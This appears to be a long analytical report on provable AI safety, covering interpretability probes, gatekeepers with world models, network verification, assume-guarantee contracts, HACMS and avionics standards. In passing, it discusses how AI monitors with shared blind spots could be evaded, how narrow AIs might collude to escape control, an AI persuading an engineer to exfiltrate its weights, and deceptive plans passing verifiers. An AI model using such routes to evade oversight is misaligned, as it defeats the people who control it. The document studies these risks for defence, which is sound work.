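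The frozen copy passed a real test, but the test was Goodfire's own and covered one behaviour over 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues accept that the result might change with more training. Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels, so a consistent mistake by Gemini might not show up, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

Goodfire also stresses that probes could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the training tried to raise the scores of other probes, not the ones that detect false claims.

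Using interpretability in training also creates a problem for Amodei's proposal to use it as an independent safety test. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute and testing with different, more thorough ones. But it acknowledges that many of today's best tools share the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a network that defeats one may defeat others. It describes this and other possible solutions as hypothetical.

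Guide Labs uses a different defence, making Steerling-8B's concepts part of the calculation that produces each word, whereas a probe reads the network from outside. The concepts therefore affect the model's output, but a concept can still carry more information than its name suggests. Training rewards correct word predictions, so it can add extra information to any concept that helps make them. To limit this, Guide Labs often replaced the model's predicted concepts during training with the labelled ones, which can't carry hidden information. It phased this out towards the end of training so that the model would learn to work without labels.

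The same concern affects the company's finding that larger models are more readable. Three of its four measures track what the training directly encouraged, such as matching the concept labels. For the fourth, a language model judges whether the words a concept makes more likely fit its name. Steerling-8B scored 3.73 out of 5 on this measure before any training aimed at those words, which is better evidence that the names mean something.

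The objection applies least to weight sparsity, because its training doesn't reward a model for seeming readable. The training limits the number of nonzero weights, and a model can meet that limit only by actually having few of them. The same weight can still serve several functions, and Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their more complex circuits still overlapped. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test is useful here because it was not part of the training.

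### Which methods allow proof

A sparse circuit is the best candidate for a proof. The quotation-mark circuit, with 12 parts and nine connections, is small enough that a solver could plausibly check it against a specification, as Somani did with other circuits. For the bracket circuit, the solver should find a long list that the circuit gets wrong. Gao and colleagues tested each circuit with the rest of the network fixed at average values, but did not prove anything about the circuits. Those values vary when the model is in use, so a proof about the complete model would have to bound their effect on the answer.

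Steerling-8B supports inspection, but it allows exact calculation only in its last layer. There, an auditor could prove facts such as how much removing a concept's contribution changes a word's score. The auditor would have to test whether a concept becomes active when it should and whether its name is accurate.

Goodfire's method only lets developers inspect a network and gather statistics about its behaviour. Its probes can make a network more truthful on average, but about 15 per cent of their alarms are false and they miss over 40 per cent of hallucinations. A developer who needs a guarantee about a network trained this way will have to get it from a separate check on what the network is allowed to do.

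## What a proof about an AI system covers

Such a check needs a rule to enforce and a way to predict what each action will do. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of designs that have both, which they named guaranteed safe AI. Each design has a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a program called a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

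The proof usually sets an upper limit on the probability of harm. The proof is only as good as the model and the specification it starts from, so the framework depends heavily on premise 4, that people can state precisely what matters for safety.

### How a gatekeeper lets an opaque network act

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a British research programme around one such design. AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, and teams of people would audit both. A network that nobody can interpret could then help run an electricity grid, for example, but a gatekeeper would let it act only with a proof that the specification will hold. An AI would search for the proof, and a small verified program would check it. If the check failed, a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over.

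A warehouse truck shows how this can work. Once a second, a network proposes a move, and v is the highest speed the truck would reach during it. The specification is that the truck must not hit anything. In the world model, obstacles stand still, the truck covers at most v metres in the next second, and it then needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, as in the earlier braking example. The gatekeeper allows the move if

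v + v² / (2μg) < distance to the nearest obstacle

With μ = 0.5 and an obstacle 10 metres away, a move at 5 metres a second needs about 7.5 metres, so the gatekeeper allows it. A move at 8 metres a second needs 14.5 metres, so the gatekeeper brakes instead.

This one-second check guarantees that a truck with room to stop now will always have room to stop, whatever the network proposes, because the gatekeeper allows only moves that preserve that room. *RECREG* (2026) applies the same idea where outcomes are uncertain. Its gatekeeper allows an action only if a backup policy could then keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state, within a set number of steps, below a threshold.

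### Proofs about the network itself

A verifier can also examine a network before anyone uses it. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system under development in the 2010s to tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of over two gigabytes, large enough to be a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They found that 45 small networks totaling under three megabytes could replace it. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

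Testers had run earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distance and speed vary continuously, so a failure could lie between any two tests. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues instead tried to prove properties of the network, such as that it advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

Their solver searches for an input that violates the property. Once it is known whether z is positive, a neuron with the rule max(0, z) simply passes z on or outputs zero. Each network has 300 such neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. The solver tries both cases for a neuron only when it has to, and doing so for about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

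The left-approach property held. Two other properties, which say that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, each held on 42 networks. One property took 50 hours to prove for a single network, and on another the solver ran out of time. The solver also found an input on which a network gave different advice from the original table. This fault had already shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

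These results were an advance on testing, but they were not machine-checked proofs. The solver used rounded arithmetic for speed, which could in principle hide an error, and Katz and colleagues left producing independently checkable proofs to later work.

Since 2020 researchers have compared tools of this kind in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its benchmarks range from the ACAS Xu networks to image classifiers with millions of weights, which are still far smaller than large language models. In many of the competition's problems, the tools must determine whether small changes to an image can alter the network's answer. This property is easy to specify because it compares the network's answers with one another, so it doesn't require a definition of the objects being classified.

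### Why the world model sets the limit

Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice, and left open whether aircraft that follow it will miss each other. To prove that, someone would need a model of how aircraft move, and the result would apply to real aircraft only as far as the model was accurate. For any harmful event H,

real probability of H ≤ probability of H proved in the model + D

Here D is the total variation distance between the model and the world, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its probability in the world. H is an event, so its two probabilities differ by at most D.

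If the proof limits harm to one in a million and D is one in a thousand, the real probability is at most

0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001

Even a proof that the model contains no harm at all would only lower this limit to 0.001. Halving the model's error would nearly halve the limit. Over a million uses, the inequality allows about a thousand harmful outcomes, and only one of them comes from the number that the verifier proved.

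The actual risk may be far below this worst-case limit, because D also counts errors that are irrelevant to harm. In a detailed model, these errors quickly make the inequality useless. For example, if a model assigns a 50 per cent chance to each of 1,000 independent yes-or-no details, and the true chance is 60 per cent, D is above 0.99. A useful world model therefore has to leave out nearly everything except the few quantities that determine whether harm occurs.

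Errors also add up over time. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that after n steps, the probabilities in the model and in the true environment can differ by up to n times the error per step. To keep D at one in a thousand over 1,000 steps, the model must have an error of at most one in a million at each step. Small risks from separate decisions also add up, so *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets one threshold for withholding a single prediction and another for the total extra risk over the system's whole deployment.

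Only observation can establish that a model is accurate to one in a million. If the model assigns a dangerous event zero probability, then by the 3/n rule it takes about three million observations of the same situation, without the event, to show that the true probability is below one in a million. Much of the testing that the proof was meant to replace is therefore still needed for the world model. This shift is progress, because a wet floor doesn't behave differently when someone measures it, as an AI system might, and one well-tested model of tyres can be used for many AI systems.

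The observations also have to cover whatever the AI might do. *RECREG* assumes a limit on the model's error for every state and action, including actions nobody has tried. A network that strongly optimizes for results behind a gatekeeper will tend to find moves that the model wrongly rates as safe, because the gatekeeper blocks those the model rates as unsafe.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes a related objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' framework. A plan can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the world model is entirely the wrong kind. In one of its examples, a deceptive plan passes because the AI underestimates the risk of getting caught. This failure can happen only if the verifier relies on the AI's own beliefs. In the British design, people audit the model, though auditors can share a mistaken assumption too.

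### Biology, people and hardware

Dickson argues that no adequate model exists for the threats people fear most. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines that provably refuse to make dangerous viruses. Dickson replies that proving a new sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading group simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a starting state, and a map of just one cubic millimetre of brain, a millionth of the whole organ, took up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

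Omohundro answered that physicists already have complete equations for everyday matter. That may well be true, but nobody can solve those equations for a cell, and engineers use simpler models that they have checked against experiments. There are no such experiments for a virus that has never existed. Dickson's essay is weaker on how much AI can help. Dickson predicted that AI would give major help with these threats only once it was superintelligent, but AI now writes very long proofs. Those proofs do not, however, supply the models and measurements that were Dickson's main worry. Supporters of the approach concede part of this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees, but says that they "remain challenging to construct".

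Some harms are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it with a false caption, so no test of the image alone could identify misinformation. Dalrymple's plan gives a specification that limits the probability that an AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This comparison is sensible, but someone still has to define "injured" in terms of what the model describes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the choice of harmful event to the designer. So does *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which estimates upper limits on harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. It requires only that harm be an event that either happens or doesn't.

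AI can help write specifications by translating ordinary language into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that these translations usually have correct grammar but often change the meaning. For example, a translator might turn "never destroy customer records" into a ban on the delete command, which would still let an agent overwrite every record with blanks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs.

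Hardware is another gap. A proof describes a particular design, and Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches it and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's open questions.

Known failure rates are easier to deal with. If a controller's chip fails on one journey in 100,000, the controller fails at least that often, even if its software is proven to fail on at most one in a million. Two such chips that fail independently would both fail on only one journey in ten billion. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* recommends building up guarantees in this way from measured sensor failures, error detection and redundancy. It excludes deliberate attacks, and an attacker who can disable one chip may be able to disable an identical second one.

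### Coarse limits and cautious models

The coarse rules that Omohundro favours could start with rules people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories. A DNA synthesis machine might be allowed to make only sequences on an approved list. To prove that its software obeys this rule, a verifier only has to reason about comparing two strings of letters. Experts would still need to know biology to compile the list, and they could make mistakes. The rule would also stop researchers from making a new vaccine until someone had approved its sequence.

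Two recent theorems resemble Rice's theorem, and the same reply applies to both. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces a similar limit to the finite amount of information in any set of axioms, so more computing power would not remove it. A cautious gatekeeper will therefore reject some safe programs, but it can still reject every dangerous one.

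If a world model overstates the danger in every situation, the real probability of harm is at most the proved one, and D drops out of the inequality. For example, the truck's gatekeeper could assume ice everywhere, with μ = 0.1. With an obstacle 10 metres away, the highest speed it allows would fall from 6.1 to 3.6 metres a second. If it also allowed for people walking towards the truck at 2 metres a second, the limit would be about 2 metres a second. A warehouse operator might accept that, but few people would buy a car that always assumed the road was icy.

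*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses measurements to calculate, for each state and control setting, how far a simulator's prediction may be from the real system, and gives a confidence level for the result. An engineer can then add the right margin to each prediction instead of assuming the worst everywhere.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does something similar for software agents. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest chance of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. V₀(s) is 1 if s is already unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a state that is still safe,

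Vₖ(s) = the largest value, over all allowed actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. Because the formula takes the worst allowed action at every step, the result holds for any controller, however opaque. The method then replaces the single probability P with a range estimated from data. If each step has between a 0.1 and a 0.3 per cent chance of corrupting a protected file, the cautious limit for ten steps is

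1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

The limit holds only if the true probabilities lie within their ranges, which the method establishes with a stated confidence. The limit also requires that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A server that starts to behave differently after its hundredth request would violate this condition, unless the state included a count of requests.

### Checking the model while the system runs

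An accurate world model can become wrong when conditions change, so both versions of the British plan include monitors that compare incoming observations with the model's predictions. If the truck brakes and slows only half as fast as predicted, the monitor can warn that the floor is slippery and switch to the backup controller. This works well when the first error is small and there is time to react, but it doesn't help if the first sign of a mistake is the harm itself, as with a virus that has already left the laboratory.

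*Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that run-time monitoring is the only agent verification method that companies have demonstrably put into production, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one experiment the survey cites, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to finish their tasks safely. One likely difficulty is that a blocked step can leave a job half done. If an agent cancels a customer's old insurance and is then blocked from buying the new policy, the customer is left uninsured. A truck can usually stop safely, but many office tasks have no equivalent fallback unless the designers make each step reversible.

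### Which harms a proof can rule out

The case for proof is strongest for digital systems, because engineers designed the environment and can describe it almost exactly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that access controls govern which resources a process can read or write, and that limits on data leaving a system hold. Ammann's plan also starts with cybersecurity, after the programme gave up the gatekeeper as its main goal. The plan cites an American military project in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

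The rules have to concern what the system does at its own boundary. A commenter on Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database elsewhere on the internet. Nobody can, because the proof would need a description of every other system the program might reach. But a verifier could prove that the program contacts only five named servers, and the servers' owners could decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

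For cars, drones and power grids, each side is partly right. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) accepts that nobody can yet prove that a self-driving car will never crash, and argues for proving limits on the probability of a crash instead. It also warns that differences between simulation and reality can make the remaining risk look smaller than it is. Proven limits can be useful where engineers have measured the relevant physics over the whole range of use. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications similarly exclude problems that lack a scientific consensus or are too sensitive to their starting conditions. Dickson's stricter demand, for a guarantee of no physical harm at all, cannot be met.

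Biology supports the critics' argument, because no one can currently prove that an unfamiliar virus or protein is harmless. A list of approved sequences can still restrict what a particular machine makes, but it doesn't protect against machines that lack the check or approved sequences whose danger the experts missed.

The critics are also right about persuasion, manipulation and most other harms that depend on how people react. These harms have no agreed specification or accurate model, and people can change their behaviour in response to the system. A provable rule might limit how many messages a chatbot sends or require it to disclose that it is an AI, but a single message that follows those rules could still persuade someone to do something disastrous.

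The limits of a proof matter even for threats that look entirely digital. A proof might show that no network connection can carry an AI's weights out of a data centre, but it would not rule out the AI persuading an engineer to copy them onto a drive.

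## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Premise 5 is that guarantees about a system's components yield a guarantee about the whole. One problem is that an engineer could copy an AI's weights onto a drive through a part of the system that the network proof does not cover. Whether the premise holds depends partly on where designers divide the system.

### Three ways to divide an AI system

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that people use a large collection of AI services, divided by task, instead of one general agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need to know a lot about history and engineering. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could become as capable as an AGI without any system rewriting itself.

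The AI services Drexler proposes can be opaque inside. Developers would control each service from outside by limiting what information it receives and what it remembers between tasks, and would test it on its own before combining it with others. Independently built services would then check its work for flaws.

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a review of the 2019 report, Drexler admits that he expected specialized systems, whereas a single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. General agents also look easier to build than the report assumed. Drexler still sees no good argument for building them instead of structured teams of models with narrow roles.

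The company Conjecture would divide AI into steps of reasoning that people can follow. Its paper *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) says a chess program should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Some components may be neural networks, but developers should keep the number of parts that nobody understands to a minimum and record where each one is. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, in which the keyword "unsafe" marks code exempt from the usual guarantees about memory. A later summary by Conjecture recommends using language models sparingly and training each for a specific, predictable task.

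Under Conjecture's approach, the finished system should stay within the human range of ability, where people have long experience of laws and institutions that work. A commenter objected that people can't reliably make even a company of ordinary humans behave well. Conjecture concedes that its approach is slower and does not prevent misuse. It has withheld most of the technical details, so outsiders have little to evaluate.

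Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to understand the world without trying to change it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes an original design with two parts, neither of which pursues goals. One forms theories about the world, and the other answers questions and states how uncertain the answers are. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing the system. Canada and Germany promised the non-profit up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models.

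### What LawZero's safety case covers

The current design, which Bengio and colleagues describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, has three stages. Software first rewrites the training text to distinguish "X is true" from "someone claimed X". A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given the evidence. Finally, ordinary code that people can audit decides what to do with the estimates. Before releasing an answer, this code has the Predictor estimate how much the answer would add to the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions, so it has no direct incentive to influence what people do.

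The safety argument ends in a short inequality:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the researchers group randomly initialized Predictors by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Suppose a disaster would require the Predictor to understate the risk on 40 separate questions, and a random Predictor has an independent one-half chance of doing so on each. Then R is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most about one in a billion.

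These numbers are only an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A Predictor that was slightly too optimistic about everything would understate the risk on all 40 questions, and R could then be far larger. Training penalizes such a bias only to the extent that it shows up in the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that both C and R are small, and they propose experiments to test their assumptions.

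*AI and World Models* (2026) criticizes the original design on the grounds that nobody can prove general results about its two parts if both are neural networks. The newer argument partly avoids this problem by bounding the chance that training goes wrong instead of analysing the finished network. But it covers only a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude agents built on top of it and leave to future work whether several Predictors remain safe when they interact. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is now working on agents.

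### How the promises of separate parts link up

Engineers combine guarantees by a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract, which promises something about the part's output provided that its input meets a condition. The basic rule for two parts in a row is simple:

- Part 1 guarantees B whenever A is true.
- Part 2 guarantees C whenever B is true.
- Together, they guarantee C whenever A is true.

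A computer can check that the contracts fit together without looking inside the parts. If engineers replace a part, they only have to prove that the new one satisfies the old contract.

The warehouse truck from the previous section shows what happens when contracts do not fit together. Its gatekeeper allows a move if the truck needs less room than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Suppose the sensor that measures this distance is guaranteed accurate to within 0.2 metres. The obstacle is 9.8 metres away, and the sensor reports 10. The network proposes a move at 6.1 metres a second, which needs about 9.9 metres, so the gatekeeper allows it and the truck hits the obstacle. Both components met their contracts, but the gatekeeper's contract assumed that the reading was never too high, which the sensor's did not guarantee. Subtracting 0.2 metres from every reading would fix the mismatch.

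Contracts can also fail because they are circular. Suppose two programs exchange numbers at the same instant, and each promises to send a number below 100 if the number it receives is below 100. Both could send 500 forever without breaking this promise, since neither receives a number below 100. The contracts work if they refer to time. Each program then promises that its first number will be below 100, and that each later number will be too if all the numbers it has already received were. Neither program can be the first to send 100 or more without breaking its promise, so all the numbers stay below 100.

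### How small risks add up

Many parts can keep their promises only with a certain probability. Suppose that a system has 100 parts that must all work, and each fails on one use in 10,000. The chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

P(at least one fails) ≤ 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

This limit of 1 per cent holds however the failures are related. If two parts fail on the same use, the sum counts that use twice, so it could overstate the failure rate but not understate it. If the failures are independent, the true rate is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.995 per cent. If all 100 parts always fail on the same uses, it is only 0.01 per cent.

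The sum of the parts' failure rates grows with the number of parts. To keep that sum within 1 per cent, a system with a million parts would need each to fail at most once in 100 million uses. The failure rates must also be correct for the inputs the parts actually send one another, which may differ from those testers used.

Backups are harder to assess. Suppose that two detectors look for dangerous actions and each misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same action only once in a million times. But if the second detector misses everything that the first one misses, it adds nothing, and the combined rate is still one in 1,000. Even a small overlap is costly. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a blind spot that they share, and the rest are independent, the chance that both miss is

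0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

This is one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent detectors. Two AI monitors trained on much the same text probably share some blind spots, and an attacker will look for them. Testing the pair together would reveal the overlap, but by the 3/n rule, the pair would have to catch all of about three million dangerous actions to support a claim that it misses no more than one in a million.

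Drexler's plan to have services check one another therefore needs services that fail in different ways and don't cooperate against their users. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the paper by Bengio and colleagues that proposed Scientist AI, considers narrow AIs that lack the skills, such as hacking and persuasion, to escape human control alone. If these AIs are agents that try to preserve themselves, those with complementary skills might collude. Copies of the same system are a particular concern because they are likely to share goals.

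Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent collusion by using diverse systems, having some compete to find flaws in the others' proposals, and giving the critics no memory of earlier rounds. These measures are sensible, but diversity is harder to achieve when one general model fills every role. Drexler points out that further training and different prompts can make copies of a model differ. The copies may still share mistakes from their original training.

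### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

The best evidence that guarantees about the parts can combine into a guarantee about the whole comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. Its engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

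Much of the security came from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program can use and which programs can exchange messages. In 2009 a research team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's code, roughly 8,700 lines of C, matches its specification. The project took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 lets a program read or change only what its access rights allow.

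This guarantee lets engineers run software they don't trust on the same computer as the software that flies the aircraft. They don't have to prove anything about the untrusted program, because the kernel confines it to its own compartment. The HACMS engineers also wrote contracts for the main components and used a tool called AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment) to check that the components fitted together.

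In 2015 a team of professional hackers had six weeks to attack the Little Bird helicopter. DARPA let them start with access to a software compartment that ran non-essential functions such as the camera. They failed to break out of the compartment or disrupt the helicopter's operation. Earlier in the programme, attackers had been able to take over a quadcopter that ran ordinary software.

HACMS has become an important precedent for the British programme on guaranteed safe AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, which funds the programme, Dalrymple says that HACMS proved that verified software can be "meaningfully secure". Dalrymple hopes to use AI to do the same work faster and more cheaply, perhaps starting with a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA is not a neutral judge, since it had just chosen Kathleen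 Fisher, who led HACMS, as its next chief executive. But in the agency's plan of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges the main drawback, which is that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

The result also depends on the hardware, because seL4's proofs assume the processor works as described and don't cover leaks through timing. Proofs about the kernel's code could not have prevented Meltdown, an attack published in 2018 that used timing to read protected memory on many common processors.

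Isolation has a further limit that matters more for AI, which is that it does not restrict the content of permitted messages. If a compartment has permission to send the flight computer a destination, the kernel will deliver a dangerous destination just as it delivers a safe one. Preventing this would require a contract for the content of messages, and the flight computer would have to check each message against it.

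### Accidents in which nothing broke

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents happen even though every component meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. But the jolt of the legs unfolding high above the surface could produce the same signal. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, and the software followed its written requirements.

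Investigators concluded that the software had probably taken the early signal for a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres a second. With Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres a second

which is nearly 80 kilometres an hour.

In contract terms, the software assumed that a touchdown signal meant the lander was on the ground, but no other part guaranteed this. A formal check could have found the gap only if somebody had written the assumption down. A proof that the software met its written requirements would have succeeded without preventing the crash.

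Leveson proposes starting with the accident that must not happen and working out what each part must do to prevent it. The lander's engines must keep running until it reaches the ground, so the software must ignore any touchdown signal from before the final descent. The method treats the system as a set of controllers, including operators and managers, that act on something and receive feedback. In a data centre, the controllers would include the engineer who can copy the weights.

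This objection makes premise 5 depend on premise 4, because contracts for the parts can together guarantee that the whole system is safe only if people have correctly specified what safety means for that system. The objection does not refute assume-guarantee reasoning.

### Readable parts in an unreadable whole

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that some properties do not carry over from parts to wholes. A person can understand how a transistor works, how transistors form a processor, how a processor runs Python, and how a Python program trains a neural network, and still not know what the trained network is doing. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that every logic gate in a computer works properly without learning whether the program running on it is malicious.

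Wentworth extends the argument to goals. No transistor tries to deceive anyone or preserve itself, but if AI agents are possible, engineers can build them from transistors. Even a group of well-meaning people may form a harmful organization if none of them can see the effects of what they do together.

Defenders of modular design reply that engineers choose how to combine parts and often build large systems that people can understand. A programmer who needs to add two numbers can rely on a one-line description of what the processor's adder does and ignore its transistors. Each level of a well-designed computer has short descriptions of this kind. A trained network has a precise description of each neuron's arithmetic and a rough description of the network's overall behaviour, but usually no reliable description of the levels in between.

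The work of checking a system also depends on how many of its parts interact. A system of 100 parts has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs that could interact. If each part exchanges messages with only three others, engineers need to check 150 links. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and training does not by default limit how many of them interact in important ways.

Wentworth's objection therefore counts strongly against explaining a network one neuron at a time and expecting the explanations to combine into an explanation of the whole. It is weaker against systems whose designers gave every level a clear interface. Many proposals for teams of AI models fall in between, because the models send one another messages in ordinary language. A message such as "clean up the customer database" could mean correcting misspelled names or deleting old accounts, so it is hard to write an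 exact contract for it.

### Harmless services that combine into something harmful

Services can cause harm together without any of them having a goal. Suppose a company has one service that can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside, and another that can send email but cannot open the records. Each follows a sensible rule, but if the first passes a summary to the second, customers' private details can leave the company.

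Engineers can prevent customer data from leaking by email by labelling it. Every customer record carries a label, anything a service produces from labelled data carries the same label, and the email service blocks labelled text. If every service copies the labels correctly, the protection holds for the whole system, and nothing derived from a customer record can leave by email, however many services handle it. The drawback is that the email service also blocks harmless text, such as a monthly average calculated from customer records, unless a person or a trusted program is allowed to remove the label.

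Such a rule against pursuing a goal is much harder to find. Hatfield-Dodds's question-answering program becomes an agent as soon as someone passes its answers to a robot. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that connected services might start to act like an agent without anyone intending it. People could also deliberately use the services to build a dangerous agent.

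Limits on individual services may not limit the system they form. Suppose that each AI service in an office forgets everything after a task, as Drexler suggests, but all of them can write to a shared file. One service ends its task by writing down what remains to be done, and the next starts by reading the note. The office can then follow a plan for weeks, even though no service remembers anything for more than an hour.

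Scientist AI faces the same difficulty. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but the code around it could save its answers and feed them back in. LawZero replies that any agency would then be in code that people can read and audit, whereas in today's models it may be hidden in the weights. That is an advantage, but short, readable code can still direct a very capable agent. The loop that turns Hatfield-Dodds's program into an agent is easy to audit, but nearly everything that matters about the agent's behaviour depends on the answers the loop receives.

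### What has to be true for guarantees to add up

Guarantees about parts protect the whole only if people first decide what the system must never do and derive each part's contract from that. Every assumption in a contract then needs support from another part's guarantee, from measurements of the world, or from a rule that people reliably follow. For example, if a data centre's safety depends on no engineer copying the weights, its owners might require two people to approve any access to them.

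The parts must also affect one another only through the links that the contracts describe. The seL4 kernel enforces this between programs, but nothing enforces it inside a neural network. When Somani put small verified programs into a language model, the rest of the model could perform the same function without using them. A contract is therefore safer around a whole network, where ordinary software can enforce the boundary, than around a circuit inside it.

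Contracts also need updating as the system changes. A proof about one version of a model does not apply to the next, and a new model may use an old connection in a way nobody expected.

Engineers can meet these conditions for properties about boundaries, such as which programs can reach the flight controls or which records can leave a company. For these properties premise 5 is sound, and HACMS shows that the resulting systems can resist skilled attackers. Nobody has shown how to meet the conditions for a property such as "this collection of services will not pursue a goal of its own", because no one has a contract for a single service that would prevent the whole collection from pursuing such a goal.

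## How safety regulators treat learned and designed software

Aviation regulators start from the accidents that must not happen and work back to what each part of an aircraft must do. For the most critical software, they expect developers to give a reason for every line of code. Nobody can do that for a neural network, so regulators in Europe and the United States have spent several years working out what other evidence to accept.

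### What DO-178C asks of written software

An aircraft maker first assesses what would happen if each function failed. The result determines the software's assurance level, a grade from A to E for how much evidence it needs. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, lists the objectives that developers must meet at each level. American and European regulators accept the standard.

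| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | A much heavier workload for the crew, or injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Some extra work or inconvenience | 26 | No set share of the code |
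| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Developers write requirements for the whole program, refine them into detailed requirements, and then write the code. At levels A to C they must be able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement. Suppose that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and the landing gear is not down:

```
if altitude < 1000 and not gear_down:
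    sound_warning()
```

The developers derive tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. For the landing-gear warning, level C needs only one test, with the aircraft low and the gear up. Level B also needs a test in which the warning does not sound. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 such tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

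These tests prove much less than formal verification would, but measuring their coverage is a good way to expose code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had left in a line that silences the warning on flight 999, no test based on the requirements would run it. Coverage would then be below 100 per cent, and the developers would have to justify the line or delete it.

Software that passes at level A is therefore designed in a strong sense, because somebody has recorded why each part of it exists. It need not be verified, however, because no level requires a formal proof. A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some tests with such proofs, as Airbus had already done for parts of the A380's software.

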